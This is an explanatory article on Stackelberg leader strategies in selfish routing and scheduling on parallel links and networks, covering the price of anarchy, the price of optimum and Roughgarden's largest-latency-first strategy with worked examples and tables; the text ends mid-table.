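# Stackelberg leader strategies in selfish routing and scheduling

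## Selfish users, shared links and the cost of selfishness

Stackelberg routing is a game theory problem about partial control over congestion. Many users share a set of roads, network links or computers, and each takes whichever is quickest, ignoring the delay this causes others. One participant, the leader, assigns a fraction α of all the traffic and commits to that assignment before anyone else chooses, aiming to keep the total delay for all users small. The leader might be a network manager who fixes the routes of some of the data, or a road authority that directs some of the vehicles. Researchers study how close such a leader can come to the result of full central control. On parallel links the leader can come fairly close. Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist then at Cornell University, proved in 2001 that the leader can always keep the total delay on such links to at most 1/α times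 the minimum possible. This guarantee does not hold for some other networks.

### Links, machines and total latency

The basic model has m parallel links between one origin and one destination. Traffic flows at a total rate r and divides among the links. Each link i has a latency function ℓᵢ(x), the delay that every unit of traffic on the link suffers when the link carries a load of x. Latency functions are nonnegative and continuous, and they never fall as the load grows. A flow is a list of loads x₁, …, xₘ that add up to r, and its cost is the total latency:

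C(x) = x₁ℓ₁(x₁) + x₂ℓ₂(x₂) + … + xₘℓₘ(xₘ)

The users are nonatomic, meaning that each carries a negligible share of the traffic, like one car in a rush hour. One user changing links therefore does not affect any latency, but the population can divide among the links in any proportions. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, treat the outcome of such a model as a steady state. On the roads, daily commuters are perhaps the most likely to reach it.

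The same model describes scheduling if we replace each link with a machine and the traffic with a large mass of tiny jobs. Then ℓᵢ(x) is the time a job takes on machine i when the machine's load is x, and the formulas stay the same. *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (Kumar and Marathe, 2001) states its problem for both parallel machines and parallel edges. The equivalence depends on the jobs being tiny and the links being parallel. Jobs too large to divide need a different analysis, and so do networks in which a route runs over several links. In those networks, a route's latency is the sum of the latencies of its links, and different routes may share a bottleneck.

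### Equilibrium and optimum

In a selfish equilibrium no user can find a quicker link. For parallel links, this means that every link with traffic has the same latency L, and every empty link would have latency at least L. All users then have the same delay, so the cost of the equilibrium is L times r. The condition goes back to the transport researcher J. G. Wardrop, who stated it in 1952 together with a second principle. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) quotes the second principle as "The average journey time is a minimum." This principle describes the optimal flow, which in general differs from the equilibrium flow.

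Suppose we move a small amount of traffic from link i to link j. The cost on link i, xᵢℓᵢ(xᵢ), falls at the rate ℓᵢ(xᵢ) + xᵢℓᵢ′(xᵢ), and the cost on link j rises at the rate ℓⱼ(xⱼ) + xⱼℓⱼ′(xⱼ). If the first rate exceeds the second, the move reduces the total cost. In an optimal flow, therefore, all links that carry traffic have the same marginal cost ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), and no empty link has a lower one. When xℓ(x) is convex on every link, as it is for any convex latency, any flow that meets this condition is optimal.

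The marginal cost of a link with load x is ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x). The first term is the delay that extra traffic experiences itself, and the second is the delay it adds for the traffic already on the link. Selfish users ignore the second term. An optimal flow is therefore the flow that selfish users would produce if each link's latency were equal to its marginal cost. The theory of tolls is based on this fact.

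A selfish equilibrium always exists, and its cost is unique. Roughgarden and Tardos give a proof that goes back to the economists Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten in 1956. They find a flow that minimises the sum over all links of the integral of ℓᵢ from 0 to xᵢ. The derivative of each integral is the link's latency, so the optimality condition for this problem is the same as the equilibrium condition. The sum is continuous and convex, so a minimum exists. Two minimising flows can put different loads on a link only if its latency is constant between those loads. Every link therefore has the same latency in all equilibria, which makes the total cost the same too.

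### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of the gap between the two flows comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) imagined two roads between the same two places. Left alone, drivers would spread out until both roads were equally troublesome to use. Yet moving a few carts from one road to the other might greatly relieve the first while hardly burdening the second. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, not to address traffic policy. Frank Knight refuted that claim in 1924, Pigou dropped the passage from the second edition, and transport economists took up the two roads only in the 1950s.

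Pigou gave no latencies. The version now in use has one unit of traffic and two links, one with constant latency 1 and the other with latency x when it carries x units. The second link is never slower than the first, so all the traffic ends up on it, where the latency is 1 and the total latency is also 1. If only x units use the second link, the total latency is x² + (1 − x), which reaches its minimum of 3/4 at x = 1/2.

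Moving from equilibrium to the optimum makes no user worse off. Half of the users still have a delay of 1, and the delay of the other half falls to 1/2. But the optimum does not last, because each user on the constant link would do better by switching. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, attributes the inefficiency to users who crowd a link that is valuable only in moderation.

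A steeper latency makes the waste far worse. Let the second link have latency xᵏ. The equilibrium is as before, with everyone on that link and a cost of 1. The marginal cost of the link is now (k + 1)xᵏ, which equals the constant link's marginal cost of 1 when x = (k + 1)^(−1/k). The optimal flow puts this amount on the second link and the rest on the first, so that the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is

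1 / [1 − k(k + 1)^(−(k+1)/k)]

The ratio is 4/3 for k = 1, about 3.5 for k = 10 and about 18 for k = 100. It grows without limit as k increases, because a link with a very high k has almost no latency until it is almost full. At k = 100, the optimal flow sends only 4.5 per cent of the traffic over the constant link. This reduces the latency on the steep link from 1 to 1/101, and the few users on the constant link account for most of the remaining total latency.

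### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy of a class of instances is the supremum of the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost over that class. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed this worst-case comparison in 1999 for a different routing model, and Papadimitriou later named it. The price of anarchy is infinite with arbitrary latencies, as the example with xᵏ shows. For linear latencies, ℓ(x) = ax + b with a and b nonnegative, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is exactly 4/3, so no network with such latencies has a higher ratio than Pigou's two-link example.

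Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2008), in *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games*, found a short proof of the 4/3 bound for linear latencies. Let f be the equilibrium flow and o the optimal flow, and fix every latency at its equilibrium value ℓᵢ(fᵢ). At these fixed latencies no flow has a lower total latency than f, because all of f's traffic is on the quickest links. So C(f) is at most the sum of oᵢℓᵢ(fᵢ) over all links. This sum can exceed C(o) because it combines the traffic of o with the latencies of f. On a link where o has less traffic than f, the excess is oᵢ(ℓᵢ(fᵢ) − ℓᵢ(oᵢ)), which equals aᵢoᵢ(fᵢ − oᵢ) for a linear latency with slope aᵢ. Since oᵢ and fᵢ − oᵢ add up to fᵢ, their product is at most fᵢ²/4. The excess is therefore at most a quarter of aᵢfᵢ², and hence at most a quarter of fᵢℓᵢ(fᵢ), the link's contribution to C(f). On the other links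 there is no excess. Adding up over all links gives C(f) ≤ C(o) + ¼C(f), so C(f) ≤ (4/3)C(o).

For any other class L of latency functions, write ρ(L) for the price of anarchy. Swamy, in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, gives Roughgarden's result in a convenient form. If L contains the constant functions and xℓ(x) is convex for each ℓ in L, then

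ρ(L) = sup xℓ(x) / [yℓ(y) + (x − y)ℓ(x)]

where the supremum runs over all ℓ in L and all loads 0 ≤ y ≤ x. The fraction is Pigou's example again. Take a link with latency ℓ, a second link whose latency is constant at ℓ(x), and x units of traffic. All of it on the first link is an equilibrium, with cost xℓ(x), the numerator. The denominator is the cost after someone moves x − y units to the constant link. Roughgarden's theorem is that no network, with any number of origins and destinations, does worse than the worst of these two-link examples. Once there is a leader this no longer holds, and the shape of the network matters a good deal.

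For polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, the bound is 1.626 at degree 2, 1.896 at degree 3 and 2.151 at degree 4. At degree k it is the ratio for xᵏ computed above. A simple queue that can serve u units per unit of time has latency 1/(u − x), which rises steeply as the load x nears u. For such queues, the price of anarchy depends on how much capacity is left unused. Roughgarden's formula gives about 2.1 if the total traffic can reach 90 per cent of the smallest link's capacity, and 5.5 at 99 per cent.

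These are worst cases, and measured losses tend to be much smaller. Transport engineers usually model roads with polynomials of degree 4, for which the bound is 2.151, but the largest ratio that Correa and colleagues report from computations on realistic road networks is 1.15. They explain that much of a rush-hour journey would take just as long on an empty road. By the proof above, if at least half of every link's equilibrium latency is present at zero load, the overcharge halves and the bound for linear latencies falls from 4/3 to 8/7. A leader on an ordinary road network may therefore be able to reduce total latency only slightly, and the case for one is strongest where latencies rise steeply with load.

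Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, even with arbitrary latencies, the cost of an equilibrium is at most that of an optimal flow for twice as much traffic. The proof is short for parallel links. Let f be the equilibrium for r units of traffic, with common latency L, so that C(f) = Lr. Raise each latency function to ℓᵢ(fᵢ) wherever it lies below that level. Every link now has latency at least L at any load, so any flow of 2r units has cost at least 2Lr = 2C(f) under the raised functions. Raising the functions adds at most fᵢℓᵢ(fᵢ) to the cost on link i, and so at most C(f) in total. Under the original functions, the flow of 2r units therefore has cost at least 2C(f) − C(f) = C(f).

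The same reasoning shows that the equilibrium for traffic r costs at most 1/γ times the optimum for traffic (1 + γ)r. Correa and colleagues show that much less extra traffic is enough when latencies are linear, since the optimal flow for 5/4 of the demand costs at least as much as the equilibrium for the original demand. These results don't help an operator who can change neither the traffic nor the links.

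### A leader who moves first

The idea of a leader comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's work on markets. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, published in German in 1934, he studied a duopoly in which one firm sets its output first and the other observes it and responds. Suppose that the price is 12 minus total output and that production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm can instead commit to 6 units, the other's best reply is 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. The leader earns more than before because it anticipates the reply and cannot later change its choice.

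In Stackelberg's model, the leader uses its power to commit for its own benefit. The leader in routing has the same power, but it aims to minimise the total latency of all users, including the followers, and will put its own traffic on slow links if that lowers the total. Swamy mentions the scheme's simplicity as an attraction, since the leader need not communicate with the selfish users and no payments are involved.

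A leader strategy is a list of nonnegative loads s₁, …, sₘ that add up to αr. The followers control the remaining (1 − α)r. Link i already carries sᵢ units of the leader's traffic, so adding a follower load of x gives it latency ℓᵢ(sᵢ + x). The followers' response t₁, …, tₘ is a selfish equilibrium for these shifted latency functions. The induced flow is s + t, with cost C(s + t). All links that followers use have the same latency, and no link is faster, but a link that carries only the leader's traffic may be slower.

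The followers may have more than one equilibrium response, and the leader cannot choose among them, but every response gives the same total cost. A shifted latency function is still continuous and nondecreasing, so the uniqueness argument for ordinary equilibria applies to the followers' game, and each link has the same latency in every response. Since the leader's loads are fixed, its traffic always incurs the same total delay. The followers' common latency is also the same in every response. The cost of the induced flow therefore depends only on s, so it makes sense to ask which s is best.

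On Pigou's links, a leader with a quarter of the traffic achieves nothing by sending it over the link with latency x, because the followers join it there and the total latency remains 1. If the leader uses the constant link instead, the followers still all take the other link, but their latency falls to 3/4 and the total latency to 1/4 + 9/16, or about 0.81. The leader needs half of the traffic to reach the optimum of 3/4. If the latency is x¹⁰ instead of x, 21 per cent is enough to reach the optimum. With x¹⁰⁰, 4.5 per cent is enough, even though selfish routing then produces 18 times the optimal total latency.

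## From 1997: how much control it takes to reach the optimum

Yannis Korilis, Aurel Lazar and Ariel Orda introduced the first network model of such a leader in *Achieving Network Optima Using Stackelberg Routing Strategies* (1997). They wanted to know when a leader can produce the optimal flow exactly. Their leader is the manager of a data network, who already routes some of the traffic, including the network's own signalling and control messages. The manager may also route the traffic of virtual private networks, in which customers rent connections across a shared network. The remaining traffic belongs to users who choose their own routes.

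These users are atomic players. There are finitely many of them, and each can split its traffic among the links in any proportions to minimise that traffic's total delay. A user avoids crowding a link with its own traffic but ignores the delay it causes others. A single user with all the traffic would therefore choose the optimal flow. If many small users share the links, the outcome approaches the selfish equilibrium of nonatomic users.

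The links are parallel, and each is a simple queue with latency 1/(c − x), where c is the link's capacity and x its load.

### One user and several users

The marginal cost of such a link is c/(c − x)². The optimal flow makes this equal on all links in use, so the spare capacity c − x on each of these links is proportional to √c. If two links have capacities 4 and 1 and the total traffic is 3.5, their spare capacities must be in the ratio 2 to 1 and add up to 1.5. The spare capacities are therefore 1 and 0.5, and the optimal loads are 3 and 0.5.

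Suppose the manager carries 1 of these 3.5 units and a single user carries the rest. If the manager puts s units on a link of capacity c and the user adds y, the user's total delay there is y/(c − s − y), which increases with y at the rate (c − s)/(c − s − y)². The user's best reply makes this rate equal on all the links it uses. When a link's total load is optimal, the denominator is proportional to c, so the rate is proportional to (c − s)/c. The user will therefore complete the optimal flow if the manager takes the same percentage of each link's capacity. Here the manager takes 20 per cent, or 0.8 units on the large link and 0.2 on the small one. The user's best reply is to add 2.2 and 0.3, which brings the totals to the optimal 3 and 0.5.

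A manager with 3 of the 3.5 units cannot follow this rule on both links, because 60 per cent of the small link's capacity is more than its optimal load. Instead, the manager sends the small link's entire optimal load of 0.5 over that link and 2.5 units over the large link, where the user adds the last 0.5. *Incentive Stackelberg Strategies for Flow Configuration of Parallel Networks*, by Jing, Sohraby and Dimirovski, gives the general strategy, in which the manager places a load proportional to capacity on the links that the user also uses and the whole optimal load on the others.

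The manager can always enforce the optimum against a single user, however little traffic the manager controls. It does so by filling each link to a fraction κ of the link's capacity, or to the link's optimal load if that is lower. As κ rises from zero, the traffic this requires rises continuously from zero to the entire demand. Exactly one division of the manager's traffic follows this rule, so the strategy is also unique.

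With several users, the same calculation gives the load that each would put on each link if the total loads were optimal. The manager has to supply the rest of the optimal load on each link. It cannot remove the users' traffic, so this works only if their combined load does not exceed the optimal load on any link. Their load may well be too high on the largest link, which has the lowest latency in the optimal flow. A user with little traffic would send all of it there, and many such users can together overfill the link. Korilis, Lazar and Orda proved that the manager can enforce the optimum if and only if its own traffic reaches a certain threshold, and that its strategy is again unique.

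They also found that the threshold falls as the users' traffic grows, at least on busy links. For n identical users who together send r units, and who each have enough traffic to use every link, the threshold works out as

(C − r) · (n − 1)k / [1 + (n − 1)k], with k = 1 − C/(√c₁ · S)

where C is the total capacity, c₁ is the capacity of the largest link and S is the sum of the square roots of all the capacities. One of the examples from 1997 has six links with capacities 12, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which gives k a value of about 0.31. If the users send 27 of the 30 units that the links can carry, the manager needs 0.7 units against two users, 2.2 against ten and 2.9 against a hundred. If they send 28 units, these thresholds fall by a third.

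The threshold falls because the users leave less capacity free, but the manager must still send a fixed proportion of that capacity. Against a hundred users the proportion is 97 per cent, so the manager can enforce the optimum only by nearly saturating the network, and even the optimal flow then has very long delays. The 1997 strategy is most useful when the users are few and large. Against two users who send 27 units, the manager needs to control only about 2.5 per cent of all traffic.

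Jing and colleagues object that the manager has to send its own traffic over the slower links to achieve this improvement. In the example with a hundred users, the manager's delay was always higher than it would have been without a leader, although the network as a whole did better. Jing and colleagues propose that the manager announce a rule instead of a fixed assignment. If a user puts more traffic on a link than the manager wants, the manager withdraws the excess amount of its own traffic from that link. If the user puts less there, the manager adds more than the shortfall. This leaves a user who deviates worse off and lets the manager keep some of the fast links for itself. But the manager must observe each user's choice and react to it, and it needs extra traffic in reserve because the rule makes it add more than it withdraws.

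### Leader traffic that changes nothing

Commuters are closer to the nonatomic users of the basic model. Let nᵢ be the load of link i when all traffic is selfish, and let oᵢ be its load in the optimal flow. The analysis of nonatomic users relies on the fact that, on parallel links whose latencies strictly increase with load, followers never raise the load of link i above nᵢ, whatever the leader does.

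Suppose they did. That link's latency would then exceed the equilibrium latency L. Followers use only the quickest links, so every other link's latency would exceed L too. Each of the other links would then carry at least its equilibrium load, and this one would carry more, so the total load would exceed the total traffic r, which is impossible.

A leader who puts at most nᵢ on every link therefore achieves nothing. The followers top up each link to nᵢ, so all links in use have latency L again and the flow is the old equilibrium. If the leader puts more on a link than the nᵢ that selfish users would put there, the followers stay off it and the leader alone determines its load. Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis (2005) prove both results in *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games* and call the first kind of strategy "useless".

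One unit of traffic travels over two links with latencies 1 and 2x, where x is the load on the second link. Selfish users spread out until 2x = 1, so the equilibrium puts 1/2 on each link and has a total latency of 1. The marginal costs are 1 and 4x, so the optimal flow puts 3/4 on the constant link and 1/4 on the other, with a total latency of 3/4 + 2/16 = 7/8. A leader with at most half of the traffic cannot reduce the total latency, because it cannot exceed the equilibrium load on either link and the followers restore the equilibrium loads. For example, if a leader with half of the traffic sends all of it over the constant link, the followers all take the other link. A leader with a fraction α between 1/2 and 3/4 can send all of its traffic over the constant link and reduce the total latency to α + 2(1 − α)², which is 0.92 at α = 0.6 and reaches the optimum at α = 3/4.

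Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, asked how much traffic the leader must control to improve on the equilibrium. For parallel links with linear latencies, they proved that the least amount is the smallest equilibrium load among the links that carry more traffic in the optimal flow than at equilibrium. In the example, only the constant link qualifies, so the least amount is its equilibrium load, 1/2.

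The leader must exceed the equilibrium load on some link. Choosing a link that selfish users already overuse does not help, even though it might take less traffic. A link with latency ax + b that carries traffic at equilibrium has the common latency L, so its marginal cost is 2L − b. Extra traffic therefore does the least harm on links with a large constant term b, which the optimal flow loads more heavily than the equilibrium does. This relation does not carry over to other latency functions, and Sharma and Williamson state their formula only for linear ones.

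On Pigou's links, with latencies 1 and x, the threshold is zero. Selfish users leave the constant link empty, so any leader traffic placed there reduces the load on the other link. In general, on parallel links with linear latencies, a leader with any amount of traffic can improve on the selfish equilibrium if the optimal flow uses a link that selfish users leave empty. If selfish users already put a good deal of traffic on every link, a leader with a small share cannot improve on the equilibrium.

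### The price of optimum

Kaporis and colleagues use the same facts to compute the smallest fraction that enforces the optimum, which they call the price of optimum. A link with oᵢ above nᵢ can reach its optimal load only if the leader supplies the entire load, since the followers will never raise it above nᵢ. Their procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the optimal flow and the selfish equilibrium.
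2. On every link where the optimal load exceeds the equilibrium load, let the leader supply the entire optimal load. Followers will not add to it.
3. Remove these links, and subtract their loads from the traffic.
4. Compute the selfish equilibrium of the remaining traffic on the remaining links, and repeat from step 2 until it agrees with the optimal flow.

The procedure has to repeat because removing links changes the equilibrium. The links that the leader fills carry more traffic than before, which leaves less for the others, so a link that had too much traffic in the first round may have too little in the second. Each round removes at least one link, so the procedure stops after at most m rounds. Every unit the leader places was unavoidable, so no smaller fraction would have been enough.

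Kaporis and colleagues illustrate this with five machines that have latency 1/(c − x) and together receive one unit of traffic:

| Capacity | Equilibrium load | Optimal load | Latency at optimal load | Leader fills the machine in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.452 | 0.402 | 5.0 | – |
| 0.4 | 0.252 | 0.238 | 6.2 | round 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 7.1 | round 1 |
| 0.24 | 0.092 | 0.115 | 8.0 | round 1 |
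| 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.086 | 8.7 | round 1 |

In the first round, the leader fills the three smallest machines to their optimal loads, which takes 0.360 units. The other 0.640 units would then settle as 0.420 on the largest machine and 0.220 on the machine with capacity 0.4. That 0.220 is below the second machine's optimal load of 0.238, so the leader fills that machine too. The remaining 0.402 units go to the largest machine, which is exactly its optimal load. In total, the leader has placed 59.8 per cent of the traffic.

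We can also get this answer from the column of latencies, without running the rounds. If the induced flow is optimal, the followers must be on the links with the lowest latency in that flow, since otherwise they would switch. The selfish traffic therefore can't exceed the optimal load of those links, which here is 0.402 on the largest machine, and the leader must control the rest.

To reach the optimum, the leader has to direct three fifths of the jobs, which lowers the total latency of the five machines by only 7 per cent, from 6.76 at equilibrium to 6.30. A leader with much less control can still lower the total. The smallest machine has an equilibrium load of only 0.052, so any leader with more than 5.2 per cent of the jobs can reduce total latency by putting slightly more than the equilibrium load on that machine.

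The proportions are very different on Pigou's links with latencies 1 and x¹⁰, where controlling about 21 per cent of the traffic is enough to reach the optimum. The constant link is the only one that selfish users underuse, so the procedure ends after one round, in which the leader fills that link to its optimal load of 0.213. The total latency falls from 1 to 0.285. A leader with 10 per cent of the traffic already achieves most of this reduction, bringing the total down to 0.41.

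Kaporis and colleagues say their procedure contradicts a conjecture from the 1997 work that no leader can enforce the optimum as the number of users tends to infinity. The disagreement depends partly on which traffic is held fixed. Kaporis and colleagues fix the total traffic and let the leader control more of it until the followers fit on the quickest links. In the 1997 model, the users' traffic is fixed and the manager adds its own. On the six links with capacities 12, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1, the manager can enforce the optimum with negligibly small users only if they all fit on the largest link. A manager with about 12.8 units of its own can do this if the users send 10 units, but no manager can if they send 27, because the link holds only 12. So the conjecture is false in general but true when the users' traffic is heavy.

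### Routes that share links

In 2006 Kaporis and Spirakis extended the price of optimum to any network with a single origin and a single destination, in *The Price of Optimum in Stackelberg Games on Arbitrary Single Commodity Networks*. The rounds of the first procedure no longer work, because a route now consists of several links and different routes can overlap, but the observation about quickest links still applies. The new algorithm computes the optimal flow, fixes each link's latency at its value under that flow, and finds the quickest routes from origin to destination. Followers can only be on these routes. The algorithm then solves a standard maximum-flow problem to find the most traffic these routes can carry without exceeding the optimal load on any link. That traffic can remain selfish, and the leader routes the rest of the optimal flow.

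Reaching the optimum can take much more control than on parallel links, where some of the traffic can always remain selfish. A network devised by the mathematician Dietrich Braess has an origin s, a destination t and two junctions v and w. The links from s to v and from w to t have latency x, those from s to w and from v to t have latency 1, and a link from v to w has latency 0. For one unit of traffic, the optimal flow sends half through v and half through w without using the link between them, for a total latency of 1.5. At these loads, each of the two routes takes 1.5, while the route from s to v to w to t would take only 1. Selfish traffic would take that quicker route, which includes a link that the optimal flow leaves empty. The largest selfish flow is therefore zero, and the leader must control all of the traffic.

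Yet a leader controlling 90 per cent of the traffic can come very close to the optimum. If it splits its traffic evenly between the two optimal routes, the followers all take the shortcut, and the total latency is 1.505. The price of optimum measures only the share of traffic a leader needs to reach the optimum exactly, so it can be 100 per cent even in a network where a leader with far less could achieve almost optimal latency.

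*Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) computes the largest amount of selfish traffic compatible with the optimum in road networks with many origins and destinations. The leader directs "compliant" drivers, who might have joined a toll scheme voluntarily in return for a payment. The calculation is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, whose size grows only moderately with the network. Its variables are the amounts of selfish traffic from each origin on each link. The total selfish traffic on a link may not exceed what an optimal flow can put there, and selfish drivers may use only routes that are quickest at the optimal loads.

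Sharon and colleagues also require these routes to have the least marginal cost. With one origin and one destination, this holds automatically for any route made up of links that the optimal flow uses. With several pairs it may fail, because the links of a quick route can carry optimal traffic that belongs entirely to other pairs. No optimal flow would send this pair's drivers that way. In a small example of theirs, leaving out the condition incorrectly raises the calculated amount of selfish traffic from 1.63 units to 2.63.

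On several large and realistic road networks, Sharon and colleagues found that between 13 and 54 per cent of the traffic had to be compliant to reach the optimum. These figures are minimums and assume that the compliant drivers make the right journeys. The linear program sets how much compliant traffic to take from each origin and destination, so a random 13 per cent of drivers might not include enough people on the routes that matter. The program can also test whether a given group is sufficient, which is more useful to an authority that cannot choose its volunteers. Hoefer studies the related problem of finding the smallest number of altruists that can stabilise an optimal assignment when players have finite size, and obtains efficient methods for some cases and hardness results for others.

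All these procedures apply to a leader with enough traffic to reach the optimum. If the leader has less, the optimal flow no longer determines its strategy. Finding its best strategy is then NP-hard even on parallel links, so probably no efficient method exists for all instances.

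## 2001: three strategies for a leader with limited control

Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1997) asked when a leader can reach the optimum. A leader with too little traffic cannot reach it, but may still reduce total latency a great deal. In *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (conference version 2001, journal version 2004), Roughgarden therefore took the leader's fraction α of the traffic as given and asked how close to the optimum such a leader can always come. His users are nonatomic, and his links can have any continuous, nondecreasing latency functions, whereas the 1997 model covered only simple queues. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, credit him with first formulating the problem this way.

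Roughgarden's doctoral thesis, *Selfish Routing* (2002), separates the task of computing the best strategy for a given network, which is NP-hard, from that of finding the worst possible ratio between the best strategy's cost and the optimal cost. If a simple strategy has the lowest worst-case ratio that any strategy can achieve, it settles the second task without solving the first. The thesis also suggests that the controlled traffic could come from selling network access at two prices. Customers who pay the higher price would choose their own routes, and the operator would route everyone else's traffic.

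Roughgarden compared three strategies on parallel links. In the examples below, the total traffic is one unit, and the leader controls half of it unless stated otherwise.

### Aloof and Scale

A leader who follows the Aloof strategy routes its own α units as would be optimal if no other traffic existed. On Pigou's links, with latencies 1 and x, the marginal cost of the second link is 2x, which stays below 1 until the load reaches 1/2. An Aloof leader with half a unit of traffic therefore sends all of it over the second link. The followers also take that link, its latency rises to 1, and the total latency is 1, the same as without a leader and 4/3 of the optimum. Sending the leader's half unit over the constant link instead would have produced the optimal flow.

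With a steeper latency, Aloof can fail even when the leader controls almost all the traffic. If the second link has latency x¹⁰⁰, the optimal flow for any amount up to 0.955 units uses only that link. An Aloof leader with 95 per cent of the traffic therefore leaves the total latency at 18 times the optimum, although routing 4.5 per cent of the traffic on the constant link would have achieved the optimum. For any α below 1, higher exponents can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Aloof is nevertheless useful in proofs. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (2007) uses it to bound the harm from a leader who cares only about its own traffic.

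In the Scale strategy, the leader computes the optimal flow for the whole unit of traffic and sends α times the optimal load over each link. If the followers divided among the links in the same proportions, the total flow would be optimal, but they have no reason to do so.

Suppose the latencies are 1 and (3/2)x. The marginal cost of the second link is 3x, so the optimal flow puts 2/3 on the constant link and 1/3 on the other, for a total latency of 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. A Scale leader with half of the traffic sends 1/3 over the constant link and 1/6 over the other. The followers all choose the second link, bringing its load to 2/3 and its latency to 1. The total latency is then 1, which is 6/5 of the optimum.

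Without a leader, selfish users would also put 1/3 on the constant link and 2/3 on the other. The Scale leader exceeds neither of these loads, so by the argument of Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis it cannot change the total load on either link. The sixth of a unit it sends over the second link only replaces selfish traffic. If the leader instead sends its whole half unit over the constant link, only the followers use the second link. Their latency is then 3/4, and the total latency is 1/2 + 3/8 = 7/8, or 1.05 times the optimum. No leader with half of the traffic can do better here, because the followers keep the load on the second link at half a unit or more, and the optimal load there is only a third.

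Roughgarden notes that Scale, too, can be arbitrarily bad when latencies are unrestricted. Take a constant link with latency 1 and a second link with latency (x/0.99)¹⁰⁰⁰, which has almost no delay until its load is close to 0.99. Selfish users put 0.99 on the second link and 0.01 on the constant one, for a total latency of 1. The optimal flow puts 0.0168 on the constant link, and this small shift reduces the total latency to 0.018. A Scale leader with half the traffic puts only 0.0084 on the constant link, which is less than selfish users would have put there, so the total latency stays at 1, about 56 times the optimum. For restricted classes such as polynomials, researchers later proved guarantees for Scale that hold in any network.

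### Largest latency first

The leader should not spend traffic on links that selfish users will fill anyway. It should give priority to the links that they neglect, which are the slow ones. This is the idea of Roughgarden's third strategy, largest latency first, or LLF:

1. Compute the optimal flow o₁, …, oₘ for all the traffic, including the followers'.
2. Rank the links by their latency in that flow, ℓᵢ(oᵢ), from highest to lowest.
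3. Go down the ranking and send the full optimal load oᵢ over each link, for as long as the leader has enough traffic left to do so.
4. When the remaining traffic is less than the next link's optimal load, send all of it over that link and nothing over the links further down.

LLF ranks links by their latency in the optimal flow. All links in use have the same latency in a selfish equilibrium, so measuring current delays would not show a manager which of them to fill. LLF requires knowing the latency functions and the total traffic. Most of the computation goes into finding the optimal flow, which can be done efficiently if the latency functions are differentiable and xℓ(x) is convex.

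On the five machines of the previous section, with capacities 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.24 and 0.2, a leader with a quarter of the jobs starts with the smallest machine because it is the slowest in the optimal flow. The leader puts 0.086 on that machine and 0.115 on the next, filling both to their optimal loads. The remaining 0.049 only partly fills the machine with capacity 0.3, which has an optimal load of 0.160. The followers stay off the two full machines and spread over the other three, raising the load of the partly filled machine to 0.133.

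The last 0.049 units have no effect here, because selfish jobs would have taken their place. The other 0.201 units reduce the total latency from 6.76 to 6.46, about two thirds of the way to the optimum of 6.30. With Aloof or Scale, a leader with a quarter of the jobs would stay below the equilibrium load on every machine, so it would have no effect. A Scale leader needs more than 61 per cent of the jobs to have any effect on these machines, whereas an LLF leader reaches the optimum with 59.8 per cent.

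On parallel links, LLF reaches the optimum whenever any strategy can. For any strategy to reach it, the followers must fit on the links that are fastest in the optimal flow. The leader then has enough traffic for all the slower links, which LLF fills first.

This table gives the total latency that each strategy achieves when the leader controls half of the traffic on two links. Without a leader, the total latency is 1 in every row.

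| Latencies | Aloof | Scale | LLF | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and x | 1 | 0.813 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 and (3/2)x | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| 1 and 2x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1 and x¹⁰ | 1 | 0.396 | 0.285 | 0.285 |

### A limit on every leader

With latencies 1 and 2x, a leader who controls half of the traffic cannot improve on the selfish equilibrium. The gap between this equilibrium and the optimum is small because the second latency is linear. Roughgarden raised the exponent to show how large the gap can become when no leader strategy helps.

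For a leader with a fraction α of one unit of traffic, let the latencies be

ℓ₁(x) = 1 and ℓ₂(x) = (x/(1 − α))ᵏ

The second link reaches latency 1 at a load of 1 − α, which is the amount of selfish traffic. So without a leader, 1 − α units use the second link, α units use the constant link, and the total latency is 1.

The leader cannot reduce this. With only α units, it cannot put more than the equilibrium load on the constant link. If it has more than half of the traffic, it can put more than the equilibrium load on the second link, but that only raises the latency there above 1.

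Equalising marginal costs, as for xᵏ on Pigou's links, gives an optimal load of (1 − α)(k + 1)^(−1/k) on the second link and an optimal cost of

C(o) = 1 − (1 − α) · k(k + 1)^(−(k+1)/k)

As k grows, the factor that multiplies 1 − α tends to 1, so the optimal cost tends to α. For large k, the second link can carry 1 − α units with almost no delay, and nearly all the latency comes from the α units on the constant link. The ratio of the leader's best achievable cost to the optimal cost therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1/α, so no strategy can guarantee a ratio below 1/α for all parallel links. Roughgarden proved by induction on the number of links that LLF guarantees a ratio of at most 1/α.

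The next table compares 1/α with the ratio on these two links for a moderate and a very steep latency.

| Fraction controlled, α | Guarantee, 1/α | Ratio for k = 4 | Ratio for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.13 | 15.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.03 | 9.8 |
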